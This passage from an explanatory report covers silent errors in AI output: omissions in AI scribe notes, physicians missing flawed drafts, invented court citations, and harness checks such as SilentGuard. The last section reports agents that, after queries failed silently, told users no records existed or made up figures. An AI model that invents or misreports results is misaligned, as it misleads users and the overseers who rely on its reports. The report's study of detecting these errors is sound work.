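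The second method does all this in a single prompt, which came from the software that had earlier failed to improve the judges. The prompt instructed the model to list the facts and check them one by one, but the model could not do so until the researchers gave it time to reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
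| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and how serious it is |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |

The separate steps and the single prompt both clearly improve on the ordinary judges, but they still miss most of the flawed notes. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 100 of them lack a relevant fact. At these rates, the separate steps would flag about 25 of the 100 and miss about 75, while also flagging about 24 complete notes. The single prompt would flag about 37 and miss about 63, while also flagging about 56 complete notes.

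#### Why separate answers work better than an average

Giving a judge the list of facts solves only part of the problem. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A version that gave a separate answer for each fact reached 0.79.

Averaging those answers into a completeness score loses much of the information. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. One missing fact among about 38 lowers the score by less than three percentage points, whether the fact is an allergy or something minor. On a subset of the notes, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions. Flagging notes with a completeness score below a cut-off caught 7.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

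This makes the severity grades very important, and they may be too high. A physician co-author regraded ten facts that the system had graded as critical. Without further context, he agreed that only one was critical, and after reviewing the cases, he agreed that six were. He considered all ten clinically important, though.

#### What the list still misses

Neither method reliably flags a note when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section while the doctor's reasoning still refers to it. The separate steps flagged none of the 57 notes like this, and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor could often recover the fact by reading the whole note, but would miss it by looking only in the usual section.

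The separate steps also detect false statements poorly, because an invented fact doesn't remove any true ones from the list. Anyone using them would need a groundedness check as well. The single prompt detected both kinds of error well.

The test may favour these methods, since the researchers also used lists of facts to build it. They counter that a cruder list-based method with entirely different prompts separated the pairs about as well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which system had given which verdict. He agreed with the separate steps on all ten, but he was again one of the authors, and the sample was small.

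The researchers found a more serious problem when they ran both methods on 261 real scribe notes from their earlier census. Of these, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error.

| Method, on real scribe notes | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods caught more omissions, but false alarms rose seven- to eightfold. Real notes leave out more than the carefully completed notes in the test, so the methods flag more of them. Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions that the census didn't confirm. After the researchers used these real notes to reset the cut-off for the single prompt, that method flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. A clinic would therefore have to set its own cut-off using human-checked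 notes from its own scribe.

When the separate steps flagged a real note with a confirmed omission, they identified the same missing fact as the census in about three quarters of cases. The doctor can then act on the flag much faster by looking for one fact instead of rereading the whole transcript.

Hossain and colleagues also use the list to repair the note. Their system extracts medical concepts from the transcript, finds those missing from the draft, and has a language model add them with the relevant lines of the conversation as evidence. The share of the clinicians' documented facts that appeared in the AI-written notes rose in every condition they tested, by up to 7 percentage points.

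## Why do human reviewers miss the errors?

Where automated checks fall short, companies and regulators rely on people. Fox and colleagues write that the reassurance offered about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. Courts rely on human review too. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that, after more than 1,500 cases involving hallucinations, lawyers are now instructed to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently. Williams examined all the New York court system's AI rules and guidelines and argues that they offer procedures, such as training, checklists and human review, in place of evidence.

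Researchers can test human review by giving professionals flawed AI drafts and counting how many errors they correct. So far, even experienced doctors have done poorly on these tests, as have other professionals.

### What a careful check takes

A doctor can check a false statement in a note against the recording. To notice that the sore-throat note omits the penicillin allergy, the doctor has to remember the allergy or go back through the consultation and work out what the note should contain, which is much of the work of writing it.

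Clinicians find it hard to spot errors in AI-written summaries even with the source in front of them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare summaries with the consultations or hospital records behind them. The clinicians highlighted important content that was missing and then edited the summary. In 38 reviews without software assistance, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions on average, with individual rates of 70%, 63% and 20%. They removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences.

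The clinicians were co-authors, and the list of missing sentences that counted as omissions came from a language model. Only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on that list, so part of the gap reflects disagreement about what belongs in a summary.

A reviewer who notices an omission may not fix it. In another 37 reviews, software flagged likely errors, and the software and the clinicians together identified 79.0% of the omissions. But editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinicians had seen flags, according to a language model's assessment of 70 of the edited summaries.

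An unassisted review took 11.4 minutes on average, or 8.4 seconds per sentence of the source. At that pace, a doctor would need about seven minutes to check a note against a 52-sentence consultation, the average length in one of the two collections. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, cite one study in which AI scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment and another in which they saved 34 seconds per note. Those figures presumably already account for any checking the doctors did. A doctor who checked every note as thoroughly as the clinicians in the experiment did would probably spend more time checking than the scribe saved.

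The margin is even smaller for messages to patients. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message, though the effort of reviewing them may offset this. Unused drafts also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received.

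People are also less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that found this effect among 2,784 participants who labeled data with suggestions from an AI system.

### Four flawed drafts

The best-known test of professional review is a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. The patients were fictitious. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

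- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about a stomach bug to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error in the AI-drafted messages, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed about two thirds of the errors. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

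Fox and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people, unlike LLM judges, catch omissions about as often as factual errors, "about a quarter to a third of each". That overall rate is consistent with the counts published by epocrates, which reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each error, so 5 to 7 (25% to 35%) succeeded. The evidence comparing omissions with factual errors is much weaker because it comes from four drafts. Five physicians caught the omission in the ketoacidosis reply, which is the bottom of the range.

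All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. They may also have taken less care because no real patient was waiting. On the other hand, Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. This effect could be stronger in daily use if errors are rarer there than four in 18.

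### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

One of the clearest demonstrations is a mammography experiment that didn't involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82.3%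 to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

AI training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

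Half the physicians received six recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. All the physicians had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect of the errors.

It also compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy well below the level without AI.

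Warnings about specific cases appear to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them on 72 physicians trained in AI, again with six cases and three flawed recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

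The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Such a traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. If they miss an omission, as LLM judges usually do, the physician may see a green light beside an incomplete answer.

Nine of the experiments in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, and four didn't. Five of the nine had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. The choice of participants and tasks is a fair objection to the older research, but the physicians in Pakistan and in Biro and colleagues' experiment were also working in their own field.

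### Do fluent wording and citations lower vigilance?

There is little direct evidence that the polish of AI writing causes these misses, though many people blame it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers couldn't tell the two apart, but comparing true text with false text doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. A direct test would present the same false statements in polished and clumsy wording.

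In the mammogram experiment, people deferred heavily to advice that was only a category on a standard scale. Polished prose therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may make the problem worse.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

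With the system's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. But on average, their review made the answers no more accurate than the system's own.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. What happened next depended strongly on the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Cases | Kept the right answer |
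|---|---|---|
| None supported the system's answer | 25 | 92% |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 35% |

No passage could have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians mistook passages on the right disease or drug for proof of the answer. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A particularly tempting wrong answer might look better supported, and physicians might also be more likely to accept it even without citations.

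A common recommendation is to have people decide before they see advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to do this. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had all decided first, but they still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases.

Other studies found that citations help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the answers included sources. When the model was wrong, people were most accurate if they saw sources without an explanation, which suggests that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

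*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant helped law students review default judgments, which courts grant because the defendant never responded. The 66 students checked cases against legal requirements, and the assistant offered recommendations with citations to the documents. For requirements that involved a long document search, the assistance cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

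The mixed results may depend on how easy a citation is to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A law student can open the cited page and see whether a required document is there, but a physician has to judge whether a textbook passage settles a difficult diagnosis.

Many readers don't check the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), when an answer had a single citation, people checked it in only 24 of 96 cases. Trust was lower among people who checked more, though distrust may have led them to check. A citation supports only what an answer states, so it can't direct a reader to a fact the answer leaves out.

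### Why a clean sample proves little

A hospital might test its AI scribe by having clinicians check 100 notes. If they find no serious errors, how reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to catch such errors.

Let $r$ be the share of notes with a serious error, $s$ the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and $n$ the number of notes they check. The chance that any one note has an error and the reviewer catches it is $rs$. If the notes are independent, the chance of finding at least one error follows in the same way as the chance of missing at least one contract clause:

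$$P(\text{at least one found}) = 1 - (1 - rs)^n$$

Suppose 2% of notes have a serious error and reviewers catch 30% of them, about the rate in Biro and colleagues' experiment. Then $rs = 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.006$, and

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{100} = 1 - 0.994^{100} \approx 1 - 0.548 = 45\%$$

The hospital is therefore more likely than not to see a clean sample, even though the 100 notes contain two serious errors on average. With perfect reviewers, $s = 1$, and the chance of finding at least one rises to

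$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} = 1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 1 - 0.133 = 87\%$$

About one time in eight, even perfect reviewers would find no serious errors because the sample contained none. The table shows the same calculation for other catch rates, including those of the best and worst clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' experiment (70% and 20%).

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Chance of finding at least one in 100 notes | Notes needed for a 95% chance |
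|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 149 |
| 70% | 76% | 213 |
| 50% | 63% | 299 |
| 30% | 45% | 498 |
| 20% | 33% | 748 |

The same formula can be used to work out which error rates a clean sample rules out. If reviewers catch every serious error, the chance of their finding none in 100 notes is below 5% when more than about 3% of all notes contain one. If they catch only 30% of serious errors, that threshold rises to about 10%. A hospital that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate can't tell which limit applies.

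Real errors also tend to cluster. If a scribe fails mainly in telephone consultations, even a large sample of clinic visits could contain no errors.

### Readers who know the facts

People do find failures that software misses. A human reader discovered most of the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant. Bedi and colleagues' software flagged 56.7% of the omissions in the reviews that used it, and the clinicians found another 22.3%. The doctors at the University of California, Davis, who rated their own AI-written notes also reported many omissions.

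These readers had advantages that many people who sign off on AI output lack. Wu knew the projects and routines that the assistant was reporting on, so an invented crisis or a missing reply could look odd. The doctors in California had been in the room with the patient. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study had the full source and were asked specifically to look for missing content. By contrast, the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment knew only what they were shown about the patients, and their task was to answer 18 messages.

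Someone who uses an output may also learn of an error from its consequences, as the headphones customer did when the warehouse refused her return. But a doctor who signs a note that omits a patient's penicillin allergy may never learn of the mistake, or may learn of it only after another doctor has prescribed the drug.

Time pressure probably makes reviewers miss more errors, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on its link to automation bias as mixed. Topaz and colleagues warn that health organizations may respond to the promised time savings by expecting doctors to see more patients, which would leave less time for checking. Overloaded institutions can miss errors even without AI. An audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had already granted default judgment found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, and another 10% had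 inconsistencies that required a smaller award.

None of these studies gave the same flawed outputs to both informed users and people signing off in a hurry, so nobody has measured how much of the difference between the two groups comes from knowledge, time or motivation.

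## What harm has been documented, and who is held responsible?

Human reviewers let many errors through, so some must reach patients, courts and customers. There is much less public evidence about what happens next. The table sorts that evidence by how far anyone has traced the errors.

| What the evidence shows | How much there is |
|---|---|
| An output contained an error | A lot, from tests in medicine, law, programming and other fields |
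| Somebody acted on an error | More than 2,300 court cases involving legal filings, plus scattered reports from patients and customers |
| An error caused injury or loss | Some fines, refunds and legal costs, but very little on physical injury |

Most of the research on scribes and contract tools belongs in the first row. For example, the Ontario audit found that 12 of 20 scribes recorded the wrong drug, but the consultations were simulated, so nobody took the wrong drug.

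Healthcare Dive reported in 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told the publication that there may still be some, because such lawsuits often take a long time. On contract review, *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight*, a 2026 Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers, warns of lawsuits after company sales in which the buyer relied too heavily on AI, but it doesn't name a case.

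### Why the counts can mislead

Nobody can record a silent failure until someone notices it, so the number of recorded cases depends on who checks for errors. In court, the opposing side benefits from exposing an invented citation, and the ruling is often public. Few people have a similar reason to search a patient's notes, which are confidential. Legal cases therefore dominate the record, but this doesn't show that AI does more harm in law than in medicine.

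Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these rulings called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It consists mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It does not include fake citations that no court addressed.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings as of late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin, the researcher who tracks the cases, largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider hallucinations in court a major problem.

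But the count could also fall because the remaining errors are harder to notice. If courts catch half of 1,000 errors one year and a quarter of 800 the next, recorded cases fall by 60%, from 500 to 200, while errors fall by only 20%.

### How an error spreads through a medical record

Once the doctor signs the note described earlier, which omits a patient's penicillin allergy, a colleague may copy it into the next note, and someone may summarise it in a referral letter. The hospital that receives the letter may then use another AI system to summarise the patient's history. If so, the allergy would be missing from four documents because of one faulty draft.

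*AI Scribe Safety*, a letter by Sorin and Klang (2026) in JMIR Medical Informatics, describes how errors and omissions in AI-drafted notes can affect later care. If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. A wrong dose can carry over into the next medication list. If the reason for a treatment is missing, a later clinician may continue it without knowing why. Billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may also draw on the signed note.

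Groundedness checks on the later documents won't catch the error, because these checks use the record as the standard for correctness. Correcting the first note may not correct the copies.

Clinicians spread errors by copying and pasting long before AI scribes existed. Sorin and Klang don't measure how often scribe errors spread, but they call for studies that follow errors from the visit into later notes, referrals and orders.

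### Errors that patients found in NHS records

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began investigating AI scribes after patients complained of errors in their records. Its 2026 report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people chose to send in. Several patients had noticed errors that staff had missed. One, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo.

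Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, gives more examples from the watchdog's warning:

- A test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped the word "null". The patient was left believing they had a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis.
- A summary recorded a doctor's advice to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.
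- Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

A basic check could have caught the first two errors. Someone could have compared the summary with the test result, and the doctor should have known that Prozac never came up. The missing instruction was closer to a silent failure.

Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool had produced false diagnoses for an NHS patient, who was then invited to a diabetes screening. A clinician was supposed to review the tool's summary before it entered the record, but the errors got in anyway. Comparing the summary with the patient's history would have exposed them.

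The 44 stories can't show how common such errors are. Nearly 90% of the people in the poll who had recently had an appointment weren't aware of a scribe being used, so a patient who finds a mistake may not know that software wrote it. A mistake in a record also doesn't prove that AI was involved. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports on a survey that found many errors in NHS records generally, including missing diagnoses and medications. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians.

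### Invented citations in court

The best-known legal case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

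This failure stayed silent only while nobody looked up the cases. Searching for their names in a legal database would have exposed it within minutes, as it would most invented citations.

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases, and lawyers for 587. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where it listed a sum, which included awards of legal fees as well as fines, the median was $3,000, but one case reached $110,204. So (2026) reports in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* that the European Court of Human Rights banned a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

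Checking that a cited case exists won't reveal whether a filing describes it correctly; someone has to read the decision. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief. After the other side complained of fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

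AI can also invent facts about a client's own case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony. A lawyer could catch that by checking the trial record, but not by searching for court decisions.

Users still need to check answers from specialised tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in retrieval-based legal research tools.

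### Deloitte's report and Air Canada's chatbot

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. One was a book attributed to a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment.

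Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government said the recommendations hadn't changed. As with the fake court cases, someone at Deloitte could have found these errors by looking up the references. But the report passed through both Deloitte and a government department before an outside reader who knew the field noticed them.

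The error in the Air Canada case was harder for the customer to detect. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and Moffatt learned this only when he asked for the money.

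Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ruled that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

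Air Canada could have caught the error by asking its chatbot common questions and comparing the answers with its policy. The ruling doesn't establish what technology the chatbot used, and the conversation took place around the time of ChatGPT's release, so the case isn't evidence about language models. It matters because the tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the company's own and made Air Canada pay.

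### Who pays for the error?

Courts have held lawyers responsible for what they file, whichever tool they used. According to Healthcare Dive, American clinicians are likewise responsible for mistakes in their notes, even if AI wrote the notes. If an AI scribe omits a medication and the patient then suffers a harmful drug interaction, the patient may sue the doctor who signed the note.

The organisation that deploys the software can also be liable, as Air Canada was. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the medicines regulator, requires staff to review and approve an AI scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. It also requires NHS organisations to make sure the product is deployed safely.

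The software's vendor often has the most control over errors, but the software's user paid in the court cases, the Deloitte refund and the Air Canada ruling. Contracts can reinforce this. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by an AI agent. Buyers can negotiate some protection. NHS England recommends contracts that let a hospital monitor performance, audit the vendor and manage updates to the vendor's AI model.

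### When is a scribe a medical device?

Manufacturers of medical devices have legal duties concerning safety. In July 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) settled the status of many scribes in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. A scribe is not a medical device if its manufacturer intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. Nor is software that only drafts discharge letters or suggests billing and record codes based on terms used in the conversation. Software that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself is a medical device.

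Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, including how it advertises the product. An ordinary summarising scribe becomes a medical device if the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

Previously, a vendor had to register its scribe software as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS list of suppliers. The Royal College of Physicians objects that summarising involves medical judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include. An omitted allergy results from that selection. The college also warns that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors.

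But that earlier requirement may not have provided much protection, because British rules require outside certification only for medical devices in Class IIa or above. The tool in Fortune's report was in the low-risk class, and its false diagnoses still reached a patient's record.

The rules may change again. The independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations in September 2026 and expects a government response. Its members had agreed earlier that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to minutes from the National AI Commission.

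### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, which makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation from the manufacturer. They must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products first supplied or used commercially from 9 December 2026.

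The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, which excludes many silent failures:

| Silent failure | Harm | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A scribe omits an allergy and the patient has a severe reaction | Injury | Yes, if the software was defective and caused the injury |
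| A contract tool misses a clause | The buyer pays too much for a company | No |
| An analysis uses an outdated price | A manufacturer exceeds its budget | No |
| A shop assistant gives the wrong return period | A customer loses her refund | No |

People with financial losses can still try other claims, as Moffatt did.

Under the directive, if defective software and a doctor's failure to catch its mistake both contribute to a patient's injury, the doctor's failure doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient. A contract can't limit the vendor's liability to the patient either. The vendor may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law.

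Proving a defect could still be hard. A court must presume one after an "obvious malfunction", but a fluent note that omits an allergy doesn't look like a malfunction. Patients may have more success with a second rule, for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Under that rule, the court must presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely, although the vendor can present evidence against it. Courts will also have to decide how many errors people should expect from a scribe that comes with an instruction to check its work.

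Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for invented content, because the MHRA calls it a well-known behaviour of generative AI.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs with less than four months left before the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government still hadn't submitted a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

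The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October in which Socialists and Greens called for such rules to return. Centre-right members argued that the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

### Should the person who signs be responsible?

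The professional who signs off on the work often has information that the software and its vendor lack. A doctor was in the room with the patient, and a lawyer can look up a citation before filing it. Holding them responsible gives them a reason to check the output, gives the patient or client someone to turn to, and keeps them from blaming the software for work they approved.

One argument against holding doctors responsible is that they can't realistically catch every error, and legal responsibility doesn't make omissions easier to see. Physicians missed about two thirds of the errors in the experiment with patient messages, and checking an AI scribe's notes thoroughly can take longer than the time the scribe saves. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates criticised the MHRA's decision for relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been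 trained to assess.

The doctors who sign the notes also can't control how the product works. In Tortus AI's experiments, one change nearly doubled major omissions. A vendor can check for an effect like that across thousands of notes, while a doctor sees one note at a time. If the doctor bears all the liability, the vendor has less reason to run that check.

A common principle in the economics of law is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When an AI invents a court case, that is almost always the lawyer, who needs only a few minutes to look the case up. When an AI scribe regularly leaves out diagnoses, it is probably the vendor. A hospital can prevent other scribe errors by giving doctors enough time to review their notes and by checking the software after each update.

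## Which measures reduce silent failures, and at what cost?

An agent that gets a wrong number from a tool usually reports it, even when the number comes with a warning. Dip and colleagues found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research databases and then built SilentGuard to protect agents from them. It combines independent evidence that something is wrong, permission to abstain, and enforcement by the harness (the code outside the model). On seven open models, it cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%.

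In the main test, agents answered 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 records, such as how many tumour samples had passed quality control. The service they queried returned only a total, so they couldn't check it by reading the records. In the faulty runs, the service might ignore a condition or treat "and" as "or". The fault affected every request, so asking again didn't help. The service always sent the standard success code.

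| Protection | Evidence from extra queries | Permission to abstain | Enforced by the harness | Wrong answers in faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | 74.0% |
| A prompt urging caution | No | Yes | No | 73.3% |
| An LLM judge that can block a count | No | Yes | Yes | 70.8% |
| A warning | Yes | No | No | 70.1% |
| A warning and permission to abstain | Yes | Yes | No | 18.2% |
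| SilentGuard | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |

### Independent evidence

SilentGuard's main check uses simple arithmetic. Suppose 120 records meet condition A (tumour samples), and the agent asks how many of them also meet condition B (passed quality control). The right answer is 45. Each of the 120 samples either passed or didn't, so a working service must satisfy

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

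which here is $45 + 75 = 120$. After the agent's query, the harness sends the two extra queries itself. A service that ignores B returns 120 for the first query. It probably ignores B in the second query too and returns 120 again, so the sum is 240. Even if it answers the second query correctly, the sum is $120 + 75 = 195$. Either way, at least one total must be wrong, and the harness has shown this without knowing the right answer. It repeats the check for each condition in the request.

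The LLM judge in the table achieved so little because a total of 120 looks normal without the extra queries. When Dip and colleagues gave the same judge the results of those queries and let it block counts, wrong answers fell to 6.1%.

A harness can also check tool responses against rules for what is normal, such as that prices can't be negative. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a system that derives these rules from past responses and public documentation. When a response breaks a rule, the system adds a warning that lists other tools the agent could use. In tests with planted tool failures, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared without the list of tools, so the agents benefited from the suggested tools rather than from being told that a response broke a rule.

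Detection fell to 46% on faults outside the learned rules. The method also barely helped Dip and colleagues' agents, which still gave wrong answers in 72.2% of faulty runs. A wrong count is usually an ordinary number, so it rarely breaks a learned rule.

#### Having the service reject bad requests

A service can prevent some of these failures by rejecting values it doesn't recognise. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service that returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president". Both responses had a success code, so an agent could easily conclude that there were no vice presidents.

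The researchers traced such failures to how services describe the values they accept. If a service's machine-readable description lists the allowed values, software can reject anything else and name the valid options. Many services explain the values in a sentence or give only an example. In one case, the description of a "department" filter gave "executive" as its only example. Twelve models tried to use the filter for a different department, and all 88 attempts failed silently. After the researchers added the list of allowed values, none of 89 attempts failed.

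Agents rarely recovered on their own. Of 94 runs that ended in an empty result, the agent tried another value in 11 and never found one that worked. In 41% of those 94 runs, it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

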